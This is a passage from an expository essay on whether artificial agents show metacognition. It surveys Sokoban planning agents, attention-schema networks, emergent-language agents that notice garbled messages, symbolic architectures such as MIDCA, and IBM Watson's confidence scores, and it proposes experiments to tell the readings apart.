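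The researchers also penalised standing still less than moving, and the agent waited instead of circling. This is what we would expect if training had favoured circling as a way to gain time to plan. But the share of levels the agent solved fell from 70% to 60%. It may have learned to wait when it should have acted, or the new rewards may have disrupted other parts of its play.

Taufeeque and colleagues think some circles are accidental. Forced thinking didn't remove them all, and in a smaller network with one layer it removed only about 60% of the early ones. They doubt that most circles are just mistakes that training failed to remove, because a network without memory almost never circled, although it played worse. That comparison is weak because a network without memory responds the same way whenever it sees the same board. One circle could trap it until the time limit, so training put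 much stronger pressure on it to avoid circling.

### Does the agent compare plans?

An agent might detect a poor plan by comparing it with others. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for several plans held at once, or for a signal of each plan's value that could decide between them, and found neither. A probe could predict the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly from its activations, but they thought it was probably counting the squares the agent planned to visit. Such a count can't by itself distinguish an unfinished plan from a short one. They concluded that a plan drives the network's actions, but that their probes gave very little evidence that the network searches through alternatives.

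Bush and colleagues reported examples that look more like evaluation. In one, the agent first planned to push a box along an obvious route that was blocked, then planned a longer one instead. The arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several paths grew at the same time. But these are selected examples, and they don't show how the network rejects a route.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a planning mechanism in the 2024 network. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as holding the plan. A channel is one kind of activation, repeated at every square, and a plan channel might represent "a box will move right from here". Connections between the channels extend a path one square at a time. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another route can develop.

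In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first. The channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the slightly more active route suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

This finding qualifies the earlier failure to find a comparison, but the comparison is a local competition between activations. The researchers liken the activations to estimates of value, though they found that the activations don't reflect the penalty for each step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects the box to the target sooner. This mechanism doesn't need to measure how good or complete the whole plan is.

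### An unfinished plan or a familiar kind of board

*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an article for general readers, concludes that the network circles to form a plan. The agent may detect that its plan is unfinished and delay until it is better. But it could also use the delay to plan without monitoring its plan, if it has learned from rewards to delay on certain boards, such as those with many boxes close to walls. The researchers matched the comparison levels for time but not for difficulty, so the boards on which the agent circles may be harder, which would explain the low accuracy of its plans there.

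Forced thinking is evidence against the simplest version of the second reading. The board looks the same after six steps of standing still, so an agent that responded only to the board should still circle. But this agent has a memory, and it could have learned a rule such as "on this kind of board, wait about six steps", in which case the forced steps would count toward that wait. Circles vary in length, so the rule would have to set different delays for different boards, but a network could learn that too.

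An unfinished plan could also cause delay without the agent detecting that the plan is unfinished. If the path from the agent to its first box is incomplete or competes with another strong candidate, the plan may not determine the next move, and the agent may wander. Training could then have preserved the wandering because it was useful. This resembles Carruthers's explanation of the opt-out test, in which the weakness of a belief affects behaviour directly.

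In the paper's appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network represents the delay itself. They trained a probe to tell whether the agent was currently in a circle. Its F1 score was 31.0%, while always guessing "yes" would score 12.8%. They concluded that the network doesn't represent whether it is in a circle. However, the training data left out the first five steps of each level, when most circles begin, so the probe may have learned mainly from later circles, which could have different causes. The result also doesn't decide between the two readings, because an agent could detect that its plan is unfinished without representing that it is walking in a circle.

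The experiment that came closest to being decisive used a level built so that the agent could reach a box by two equally good paths. Without intervention, the agent took three steps to the right, turned back and went left. When the researchers strengthened either path in the agent's plan on the first step only, it followed that path without the detour. Only the plan had changed, so the plan's state caused the wasted steps. But the edit also gave the agent a direction, so it could have removed the detour by settling the next move, even if nothing in the network was monitoring the plan.

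A fuller experiment would start with a board on which the agent reliably circles. The experimenter lets the agent stand still until its plan is complete and copies the activations in the plan channels. She restarts the level and inserts the copied plan at the first step, leaving the other channels unchanged in case they track time. If the agent still circles, it is probably following a learned rule about the board. The delay depends on the plan if the agent instead starts solving the level without circling.

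To find out whether the agent detects gaps in its plan, she would then make the opposite change. Once the plan was complete, she would erase the route for the last box but leave the agent's next few moves clearly settled. She would have to repeat the edit for several steps, because the network would otherwise rebuild the route. She would also have to compare the edit with equally large changes that leave the plan intact. If the agent wanders only when its next move is unsettled, it should carry on. If it began to circle instead, something in the network would be responding to the plan as a whole being incomplete. That would be strong evidence that the agent passes the internal-source test, since the board would be the same throughout.

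None of these studies reports this experiment, but newer networks provide another way to vary the plan while keeping the board the same. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained Sokoban agents with two or four layers and read their plans with Bush and colleagues' method. The two-layer agent began with a less complete plan but caught up over the next few steps, and the two agents played almost equally well. Anokhin and colleagues don't report whether either agent circled. If the two-layer agent circled more on the same boards, that would be consistent with agents responding to unfinished plans, though each agent could also have learned from its own rewards how long to wait. An agent can also improve its plan on the way to a distant box, so the best test would use boards where a risky push is available immediately.

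## Agents that model their own attention or signal their own states

To pass the self-model test, a system must represent one of its own states as its own. The Sokoban agent's plan represents boxes and squares, and need not refer to the agent itself. One state that a system could represent this way is its attention. Researchers have built agents with a model of their own attention, and have also found such a model in an agent that learned it. In separate experiments, agents have learned to send signals about themselves.

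### The attention schema

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In a brain, attention favours some of the signals that compete for processing. In many neural networks, an attention layer gives each part of the input a score and converts the scores into weights, just as a classifier converts its scores into probabilities. The next layer receives information mostly from the parts with the highest weights.

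The neuroscientist Michael Graziano first proposed in 2011 that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, which he calls an attention schema. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, compare it to the body schema, the brain's model of the body, which helps control movement. An arm is hard to steer without knowing where it is, and the same may be true of attention. They also use the theory to explain consciousness, arguing that the schema's content leads a brain to conclude that it has subjective experience. The experiments below mainly test whether an attention schema is useful, which it could be even if this explanation of consciousness is wrong.

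### A spotlight and a map of it

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to play catch on a 10×10 grid. A ball fell one row per step, first diagonally and then straight down, and the agent had to get a paddle under it. At every step, half the pixels turned black at random, which almost hid the ball, except in a movable 3×3 window called the "spotlight", which had no noise. On each of ten steps, the agent gained half a point if the ball was in the spotlight and lost half a point if it wasn't. A catch earned 2 points and a miss lost 2.

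The attention schema was a second 10×10 grid, on which a black square marked the spotlight's position. Five agents, each trained with this grid on 150,000 games, kept the ball in the spotlight on about 85% of steps (about 3.5 of the 5 points for tracking) and caught about 70% of the balls. Agents trained with the second grid blank kept the ball in the spotlight on only about 54% of steps (about 0.4 points). Blanking the grid after normal training also greatly reduced performance, but that is weaker evidence, since a network usually does worse when it loses an input it has learned to use.

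Wilterson and Graziano point out that an agent without the schema could in principle find its spotlight, because the spotlight is the one clear patch in a noisy picture. But the agent can easily misjudge the spotlight's position. A 3×3 patch one column to the side shares six pixels with the spotlight, and one time in eight the noise leaves the other three pixels blank, so that both patches look equally clear.

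The agent's memory stored the pixels from earlier steps but not its own moves. An agent that remembered its moves could calculate where its spotlight was from where it had started, but Wilterson and Graziano didn't test one. Their result therefore shows that this agent needed good information about its spotlight's position, and a separate schema is only one way to provide that. They acknowledge that a larger network, or one with more training, might have managed without a schema.

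### A schema that an agent learned

Wilterson and Graziano supplied the map and kept it accurate, so the agent only had to learn to use it. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent would make such a map for itself. Their agent played a similar game and also had a second grid with a black square, but the square did not follow the spotlight automatically. It started in the same place, and at each step the agent chose to move it down, down and left, or down and right. The agent could use the square for anything or ignore it.

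With 50% noise, the agent earned 3.74 of a possible 4 points for tracking the ball. When the researchers moved the square at random instead, this fell to 0.93. They then trained a separate network to work out the spotlight's position from different inputs:

| Input | Spotlight position identified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Square moved at random | 40% |
| Square moved by the agent | 61% |
| Game picture alone | 60% |
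| Game picture and the agent's square | 81% |

Guessing would have been right 1.6% of the time. Even a randomly moved square gives some information, because it starts with the spotlight and both drop one row per step, so the agent's own contribution is the rise from 40% to 61%. The square did not copy the spotlight's movements, but an agent with an exact, built-in map did no better, scoring 3.73. The agent needed only rough information from the square because it could get the rest from the picture.

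The square was most useful when the agent would otherwise have been unsure where its spotlight was. Moving the square at random did the most harm at 50% noise and little harm at 100% noise, where everything outside the spotlight is black and the spotlight's position is obvious. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each of five noise levels, and they compared the square's usefulness with the difficulty of locating the spotlight only qualitatively.

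This is the best evidence that an agent can develop an attention schema without a designer telling it to track attention, though the designers supplied the square and its possible moves. The agent had no memory, so the square also gave it a place to store information, which might have been about the ball. A good player keeps the ball inside the spotlight, so a square that recorded the ball's path would also help a readout locate the spotlight. An experimenter could test this by moving the spotlight away from the ball and checking which one the square follows.

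### Networks trained to predict their attention

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, modelled the attention layer inside a network, whereas the spotlight in the game of catch is a window on a screen. They compared five arrangements of the attention layer and a recurrent network that might control it. In the arrangement closest to Graziano's theory, the recurrent network learned to predict the attention layer's output and could also switch off individual attention scores. The schema was built in, because training penalised the network for predicting its attention badly.

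Liu and colleagues tested the arrangements on teams of agents that had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. The attention schema did best in both tasks, but they describe its advantage as marginal and the results as preliminary. Graziano's theory predicts that modeling one's own attention also helps one understand other people's attention. The team scores can't establish this, because an agent that selected information better for itself would also raise its team's score.

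Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested that prediction more directly. They trained networks to classify pictures, some with Liu and colleagues' schema and some without. They then recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, and scrambled half the recordings. A second network, the receiver, learned from labelled examples to distinguish real recordings from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

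| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

An attention schema in the receiver improved performance by about 10 points when the sender also had one, and by about 2 points when the sender did not. The sender's schema made a much larger difference. Farrell and colleagues suggest that when a network learns to predict its own attention, that attention becomes more regular and so easier for others to interpret.

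Another possible explanation is that the schema can switch scores off, which leaves zeros in the recordings, and scrambling might disturb the pattern of zeros in an obvious way. An experimenter could check this by giving senders the same switches without training them to predict anything. Farrell and colleagues did rule out one simpler explanation, that the schema helps a network learn any second task. It brought no significant benefit when networks moved from one picture-sorting task to another.

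Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together. Each pair earned points for newly coloured pixels but lost most of them if both networks chose any of the same pixels. For example, 100 new pixels earned 50 points with no overlap and 18.5 with one overlapping pixel. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. The researchers conclude that the schema made a network predictable to its partner, but the partner may simply have had more empty space to fill.

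### Agents that notice a garbled message

A schema can help an agent even if the agent never communicates the schema's contents. Language models do communicate about themselves, but they may be repeating what people write. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, avoided this problem by training agents without any human text. The agents had to invent their own signals to do a task, and researchers call such signals emergent language.

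Two agents each received a private number (0, 1 or 2), which they saw only on the first of ten steps. At every step, each agent had to give two answers, one based on its own number and one based on its partner's. Each correct answer was the remainder after dividing (number + context + step) by 3, where the context was another number that the answering agent could see. For example, if the partner's number was 2, the context 4 and the step 3, the sum was 9 and the answer was 0. The agents could send one of six tokens or stay silent, and each token they sent slightly reduced their reward.

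The agents answered correctly about their partner's number 91% of the time with messages and 33% of the time without. The tokens had no preset meaning, and each pair developed its own code. The messages were mainly about the sender's private number, but the task made this almost inevitable because that was the information the partner lacked.

The more surprising behaviour involved an echo, a copy of each message that the agent received one step after sending it. During training, random tokens replaced a quarter of the messages after they were sent, so the partner received the replacement and the sender saw it in its echo. This changed only the message, not the agent's memory, its private number or any other part of the network.

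In all ten training runs, Wu and Xiao found that the sender's activations contained information about whether a message had been corrupted. One step after the message, a simple readout of these activations was right 93% of the time, whereas always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. The agents' responses varied much more between runs. After a corrupted message, they spoke again more than 20% of the time in three runs, slightly less than 10% in five and less than 2% in two, so in those last two runs they hardly ever acted on the information in their activations.

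A more sensitive test reduced this gap between detection and response. The researchers forced a mismatch and read the exact probability of speaking from the network. The mismatch raised this probability in all ten runs, by an average of 23 percentage points. Speaking rarely can also be sensible, because each message reduces reward and a correction is useful only while the partner still needs it. When the mismatch came at step 1, the probability of speaking rose by 36 points, and the agents' next message raised the partner's accuracy by 25 points compared with an unrelated message from the same sender. At step 3, when the partner usually knew the number already, the increases were 3 points and 1 point.

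The agents had no signal for "my last message was wrong", so they sent another token. In 39% of the cases where the researchers changed the outgoing message, the agent's next token matched the wrong one it had received back, and in only 5% did it match the one the agent had originally chosen. There were six tokens for three numbers, so different tokens may have had the same meaning, but this doesn't explain why the agents copied the error so often. In another version, an agent's private number sometimes changed during the game. When it did, the agents became about 50 percentage points more likely to send a token, even without a mismatch. After a mismatch, in the cases where the researchers could tell the possibilities apart, the agents almost always sent the token they would have used for the new number anyway.

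To find out what the agents compared with the echo, the researchers interfered in two ways. They changed only the echo, or they changed the outgoing message so that the echo matched the altered message. Each change raised the rate of speaking by 14 points, so the agents must have compared the echo with the message they had chosen rather than the one that was sent.

Wu and Xiao also trained agents with other kinds of feedback, then changed one token in what an agent saw and measured the effect on its probability of speaking:

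| Feedback during training | Own token changed | Partner's token changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Echo of the agent's own message | +23.1 points | −0.1 |
| No echo | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| The agent's own message from another game | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both agents' messages, unlabelled and in random order | +23.5 | +7.0 |

The third row shows that an extra input of the same kind wasn't enough, because the agents learned to ignore messages from another game. In the fourth, nothing marked which message was the agent's own, but the agents still responded more to errors in their own. They may have recognised it by comparing both messages with the one they had chosen, or by its familiar style, since each agent had its own code.

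Signals can also help the agent that sends them. Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, simulated the evolution of pairs of agents that had to escape a predator and could hear their own calls. Of 112 agents that performed perfectly, 20% depended on hearing their own call to keep escaping. Such a call helps the agent control itself, like the movable square in the game of catch, but it doesn't have to represent the agent's state as a state.

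### A self-model or a state estimate?

A robot arm's controller estimates the arm's position and uses that estimate to decide how to move, but people don't usually call this metacognition. A sceptic can say that an attention schema is the same kind of estimate, except that it tracks the focus of attention instead of an arm.

The game of catch illustrates this objection well. We could describe the spotlight as a lamp that the agent points into fog without changing the network or its training. The screen also shows the position of the paddle, which Wilterson and Graziano compare to the body schema. To the network, the paddle and the spotlight are both groups of pixels that it learns to steer, so it is hard to see why tracking the spotlight should be metacognitive if tracking the paddle isn't. Tracking something inside the machine isn't enough for metacognition either. A laptop measures its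 processor's temperature and slows down when it gets too hot, but it doesn't need a model of itself to do so.

A defender can reply that a state's function matters more than its location. Attention determines what a system processes, so a model of attention is about cognition, unlike a model of an arm or a temperature. This reply is weak when attention is a lamp-like spotlight, but much stronger for Liu and colleagues' networks, whose attention schema predicts and changes how the network weighs its own information. On Nelson and Narens's account, this is a meta-level monitoring and controlling an object-level.

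The defender can also question whether the schema must mark attention as the agent's own. The body schema represents a person's own arm without labeling it "mine", since the brain doesn't receive the same signals from anyone else's arm. Likewise, an agent with only one spotlight has no other spotlight to distinguish it from. An attention schema can also be wrong, as we would expect of a representation, just as the body schema can lead people to feel an arm they have lost.

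I find the defender's case convincing that networks that model their own attention layers have monitoring and control, but not that they pass the self-model test. The missing label may be excusable, but without it there is no evidence that the agent distinguishes its own attention from anything else. The receivers in Farrell and colleagues' work judged only other networks' attention, so they didn't have to make that distinction either.

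Wu and Xiao's agents did have to make it for messages. They also had an internal standard, which Wu and Xiao contrast with a thermostat's target temperature. A person sets the thermostat, whereas the agent itself chose the message it compared with the echo. This difference is real, but it concerns where the standard came from. A controller that learned its own target temperature would still control only temperature. The agents checked an action against its result, as systems that control movement do. To test whether they monitor an internal state, an experimenter could alter the private number stored in an agent's memory and see whether the agent detects the change before it sends any message.

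An experimenter could give an agent two identical attention spotlights, one that it controls and one that replays another agent's moves, and swap them halfway through a game. An agent that quickly began to steer by the right one would be distinguishing its own spotlight from another. A robot could find its own arm in the same way, by checking what moves when it sends a command, so the experimenter would also need a test specific to attention. For example, she could fill the spotlight with noise while keeping the map of its position accurate. An agent that only tracked position would keep relying on what it saw there, whereas one that understood how attention affected its vision should stop. Wilterson and Graziano disabled the spotlight in this way and the scores fell, but a score can't show whether the agent noticed.

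### Knowing where attention is and knowing whether one is right

An agent can model its attention perfectly without knowing whether it is about to make a mistake. In the game of catch, the map of its attention looks the same whether the spotlight is on the ball or the ball is on the other side of the screen, so the map alone can't separate success from failure, as the tracking test requires. The agent could combine the map with the picture, since an empty spotlight means that it has lost the ball. An experimenter could test whether it does this by moving the ball out of the spotlight and checking whether the agent begins to search.

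Farrell and colleagues trained receivers to tell real recordings of a sender's attention from scrambled ones, not to judge whether the sender had classified the picture correctly. The recordings came from test pictures with known answers, so researchers could instead train receivers to detect the sender's errors. They could then give a network recordings of its own attention and test whether an attention schema helps it predict its own mistakes.

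## Symbolic systems that inspect their own reasoning

A symbolic system stores knowledge as explicit statements and rules, such as "spraying a plant kills it", and it can store statements about its own goals, plans and conclusions in the same form. Programmers write these representations of the system's own states by hand, whereas researchers have to search a neural network's activations for them.

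Symbolic systems that inspect their own reasoning are among the oldest engineered candidates for metacognition. In 1995, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that a robot should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events so that it could consult its past beliefs. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 36 architectures that keep a record of this kind. A household robot, for example, might use one when planning its laundry around the weather forecast. If the forecast changed, the robot could find the decisions that depended on it and revise only those.

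### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, proposed a "metacognitive loop" in which an artificial agent notices when something is wrong, assesses the problem and guides a solution into place. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, illustrated the need for it with the example of a satellite. Mission control told the satellite to turn towards a distant star, but nobody had included a command to turn back. Once its antenna pointed away from Earth, it could receive no further commands. A satellite that expected frequent contact with Earth could have detected the silence and started looking for the cause.

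They argue that a system can monitor its own performance more easily than it can monitor the world. The world is too large to model in full, and designers can't know in advance which changes will matter, but most changes that matter will affect performance. They acknowledge that the loop will miss a change that only creates an opportunity, such as a new reward in a place the agent avoids.

The same group added the loop to a program that moved trains on request. When a user said "Send the Boston train to New York", the program picked a train in Boston and sent it. If the user replied "No, send the Boston train to New York", the original program sent the same train again. The new version had recorded how it interpreted the request, so it could identify its choice of train as the likely mistake and pick another.

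### A learner whose rewards move

Anderson and colleagues measured the loop's benefit with a simple reinforcement learner on an 8×8 grid. The learner kept a table with a value for each move from each square. It made the move with the highest value, except on 5% of turns, when it moved at random. Two opposite corners held rewards, for example 10 in one and −10 in the other. After 10,000 turns, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards, and the learner had another 10,000 turns to adapt. They tried 22 changes, with 20 runs of each.

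An ordinary learner does adapt, but slowly, because its table keeps steering it towards the old reward. The monitored learners also compared what happened with what they expected, and responded after three violations. The simplest version checked only the size of each reward. Others also checked whether rewards were taking three times as long as usual to reach, or whether the average reward had dropped. Scores are the average reward per turn after the change, as a share of the best possible:

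| What the learner monitored | Response to three violations | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | 0.530 |
| Size of rewards | Erase the table and start again | 0.545 |
| Size, delay and average | Erase the table and start again | 0.546 |
| Size, delay and average | Move at random on 80% of turns for 2,000 turns | 0.510 |
| Size, delay and average | The same, falling steadily from 80% to 5% | 0.526 |
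| Size, delay and average, graded by seriousness | Erase the table or explore more | 0.567 |

The last learner had an assessment step that scored each violation and erased the learner's table if three scores added up to more than 7. A better-than-average reward that had shrunk by more than a quarter scored 3, so after three of these the learner started again. A reward that had grown scored 1, so after three of these the learner kept its table and raised its rate of random moves by 30 percentage points. The rate then declined over 2,000 turns.

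This learner scored 7% higher than the unmonitored learner. Both could learn, so the gain came from the monitoring and the responses to it. The benefit was greatest after large changes. After a small change, when the rewards switched from 19 and 21 to 21 and 19, the simplest monitored learner did worse than the unmonitored one because it discarded a table that was still nearly right. The ranking also depends on the period measured. The learner that had explored at a steady 80% had the lowest score overall, but over the last 2,000 turns it scored 0.70 and the unmonitored learner scored 0.60.

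The simplest monitor could also be slow to respond when a good reward turned bad. It responded only after a third violation, but the learner stopped going to that reward after two visits.

Programmers connected the monitor to the learner's next step, so the system passes the control test by design. But it fails the internal-source test because it calculates every violation from the rewards it has received and their timing.

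### Following one failure through MIDCA

*Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) used the loop and an earlier program called Meta-AQUA to illustrate problems and missing detail in theories of metacognition. Work on MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture, followed. Its first cycle perceives the world, interprets it, chooses goals, plans and acts. Its second cycle does much the same to a record, or trace, of the first. The trace alternates between mental actions, such as "plan" or "explain", and mental states. Each state lists the current goal, all pending goals, the current plan, a model of the world, any discrepancies, any explanations and the last action.

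*Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes a MIDCA agent that tends a garden, where it must remove invasive plants and preserve native ones. Its rule for spraying herbicide includes the death of the target plant but omits that plants in neighbouring squares die too. The agent sprays an invasive plant and also kills the native plant in the next square.

The first cycle detects that a plant the agent should have preserved is missing, and the trace records a discrepancy. The agent then tries to explain the loss and fails, because its rule for spraying does not connect the herbicide to the second plant. The second cycle checks the trace against the expectation that whenever a discrepancy precedes the action "explain", an explanation will follow. It finds none, and so detects a problem in the agent's own reasoning rather than in the garden.

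The second cycle now searches a library of stored explanations for one that matches the failure. The matching entry attributes the failure to three conditions: the agent has just sprayed, no other agent is nearby, and its knowledge of spraying is incomplete. MIDCA turns the third condition into a goal to learn more about spraying, and makes a one-step plan to run a learning program. From examples of failed plans, that program might derive the rule that spraying a square also affects the square to the north. MIDCA adds this effect to its rule for spraying, and the first cycle resumes.

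The missing explanation works much like the representation of *unknown* that Carruthers and Williams attribute to curious animals. But the second cycle checks only that an explanation exists, so a wrong one would pass. Cox and colleagues note that if the agent had seen another gardener spraying the native plant, it could have explained the loss and would have detected no failure in its reasoning. If that gardener had actually missed the plant, the agent would have kept its faulty rule. The signal therefore shows only whether the agent finished its reasoning, and the tracking test requires more than that.

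Cox and colleagues compared this agent with a standard planner in two experiments of 2,000 random gardens each. The MIDCA agent achieved a larger share of its goals, though its lead was smaller when fewer native plants grew beside invasive ones. The standard planner couldn't learn, so learning alone might explain the difference. A better comparison would be an agent that ran the same learning program each time a native plant died, without a trace or a second cycle. Cox and colleagues consider this comparison problematic because they count deliberate, goal-driven learning as metacognition.

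### Rules that check a neural network

Recent hybrid systems attach a symbolic monitor to a neural network. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) reviews a method that learns rules for detecting and correcting a network's errors. Suppose a network that labels pictures of cars by make and country labels one picture both "Toyota" and "US". A detection rule may mark "Toyota" as an error whenever it appears with "US", and a correction rule may change it to "Dodge". People choose the conditions the rules can use, such as a clash between labels or a disagreement with another network, and a program learns from data which conditions predict errors.

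Shakarian and colleagues prove how much a detection rule improves precision, the share of a network's "Toyota" labels that are right. The improvement is

K × (error rate when the condition holds − overall error rate),

where K is the number of "Toyota" labels that meet the condition divided by the number that don't. Suppose the network labels 100 cars "Toyota" and is right about 80. The condition holds for 20 of them, of which 12 are wrong. K is 20/80, or 0.25, and the improvement is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.1. Removing those 20 labels raises precision from 80% to 90%, but it also discards eight correct labels.

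Correcting an error is harder than detecting it. If the 20 cars are really eight Toyotas, seven Dodges and five Fords, "Toyota" is probably wrong for any one of them but is still the best single guess. Relabelling them all "Dodge" would leave seven correct labels instead of eight. Without another condition to tell the cars apart, the monitor is more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for finding a better one.

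Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution-invariant if it signals errors across a set of different data sources, and they suggest that logical clashes between labels qualify. A clash between the labels "Toyota" and "US" could expose an error in fog even if every training picture was clear, which would help with the transfer test. Other conditions describe the camera or the scene. A rule based on those would fail the internal-source test for the same reason as a monitor that detects blur.

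*AI Training Manager* (2026) places itself in the same tradition but monitors a model's training, which it treats as the object level. It makes limited corrections while the training is under way, much as Anderson and colleagues' learner adjusted its exploration.

### IBM's Watson and the buzzer

In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It searched documents for candidate answers, then used hundreds of algorithms to score the evidence for each. It wasn't a language model in the present sense, because it didn't produce its answers by continuing text.

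*Jeopardy!* gives players a reason to judge their own answers. The first to press a buzzer may answer, and an error costs as much as a correct answer earns. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, explain how the system decided. It multiplied each evidence score by a weight and added up the results to get a total, E. The weights came from training on 25,000 old clues with known answers. A standard formula then turned the total into a confidence:

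1 / (1 + e^(−E))

A total of 1.5 gives a confidence of 82%, and a total of −0.5 gives 38%. On a $1,000 clue, answering would earn an average of $640 in the first case and lose an average of $240 in the second. Watson tried to buzz if its confidence exceeded a threshold calculated by a separate strategy program.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) shows why confidence matters by comparing two imaginary systems that each know 40% of the answers. Each system answers only the half of the clues on which it is most confident. The one whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones is right on 80% of the clues it answers, while the one whose confidence is unrelated to correctness is right on only 40%.

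Watson's confidence threshold for buzzing depended on the state of the game. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes the last clue before the final round, in which players can at most double their scores. If the leader has $20,000, a player with $9,900 should buzz even with low confidence, because otherwise the game is lost. A player with $10,200 may do best never to buzz, since an error could leave them with less than half the leader's score. Watson's confidence was therefore separate from the value of acting on it. In rats, researchers have had to establish this separation by experiment.

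In *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (Scientific American, 2014), the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming suggested that Watson may embody a form of metacognition. He compared its confidence rating to human self-knowledge and argued that Watson had the edge because it calculated this rating faster than its opponents could judge themselves. He is right on the functional account, because Watson estimated whether its answer was correct and used the estimate to decide what to do.

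Carruthers's objection applies to Watson more clearly than to any animal, because we know how the program worked. Murdock and Tesauro report that Watson used the same confidence scores to rank candidate answers as it did to decide whether to buzz. When it held back, it did so because its best answer scored too low, and it made no second judgement about that answer. The weights do contain some information about Watson itself, since they reflect how well each of its algorithms had predicted correct answers in the past. But Watson did not represent itself as the system that used those algorithms.

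### The designer's knowledge

MIDCA represents itself, unlike typical neural networks, which may carry information about their errors without doing so. In the garden example, its stored explanation distinguishes the agent's own ignorance from interference by another gardener. If an experimenter deleted part of the agent's rule for spraying, the agent should try to relearn it. If a second gardener instead caused the same damage to the garden in plain view, the agent should leave the rule alone. Those results would be good evidence on the self-model test, but MIDCA's designers had listed in advance what it could monitor and how it could explain a failure.

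A critic can object that this self-description is really the programmer's knowledge. A programmer foresaw that the agent might have an incomplete rule and stored a diagnosis for it to retrieve, just as a photocopier displays "paper jam in tray 2" because its engineers foresaw that fault. The objection is awkward for Anderson and colleagues, who criticise designers for trying to build in every solution at the outset, yet chose their own learner's triggers, scores and responses by hand. *A self-help guide for autonomous systems* likewise criticises ordinary systems for following their programming even when things go wrong.

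The reply is that a system can use a self-model to regulate itself even if a programmer supplied the model. Nolte and colleagues call a system metacognitive if it uses a model of itself in regulating itself, whether or not it learned that model. Their definition still excludes the photocopier, because a model of a machine's body doesn't count. People, too, can regulate their own study using knowledge they got from teachers, such as that rereading a page is a poor way to remember it. The programmer also supplied only the form of MIDCA's trace, and nobody wrote in advance which plant would die or at which step the agent would fail to explain the death.

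I think this reply is right about definitions, but a self-model's origin still affects what an experiment can prove. If a system repairs a failure that its programmers had in mind, we learn mainly that their program works. We would learn more if it repaired a failure they hadn't foreseen. Nolte and colleagues found no shared benchmarks for these architectures, so a test using unforeseen failures would also make them easier to compare.

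Someone who had never seen the program should choose the faults. They might use a herbicide that acts several turns late, or damage the planner so that it misorders steps. MIDCA expects planning to produce a plan, and a badly ordered plan would meet that expectation, so the fault would appear only later, as an unexplained result in the garden. The agent might then attribute the result to its spraying rule because its library contains that diagnosis.

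Recovery alone would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. Anderson and colleagues' simplest learner could recover from changes it had no means of diagnosing, because it erased everything and started again. The experimenter should therefore compare MIDCA with a version that relearns all its rules whenever anything goes wrong. The evidence would be stronger if a system traced the fault to its planner and repaired only the planner, even though no stored explanation mentioned it. The experimenter could then scramble the system's model of what each mental action should produce. If the system could no longer locate new faults, it must have been using the model to work out something its programmers hadn't written down.
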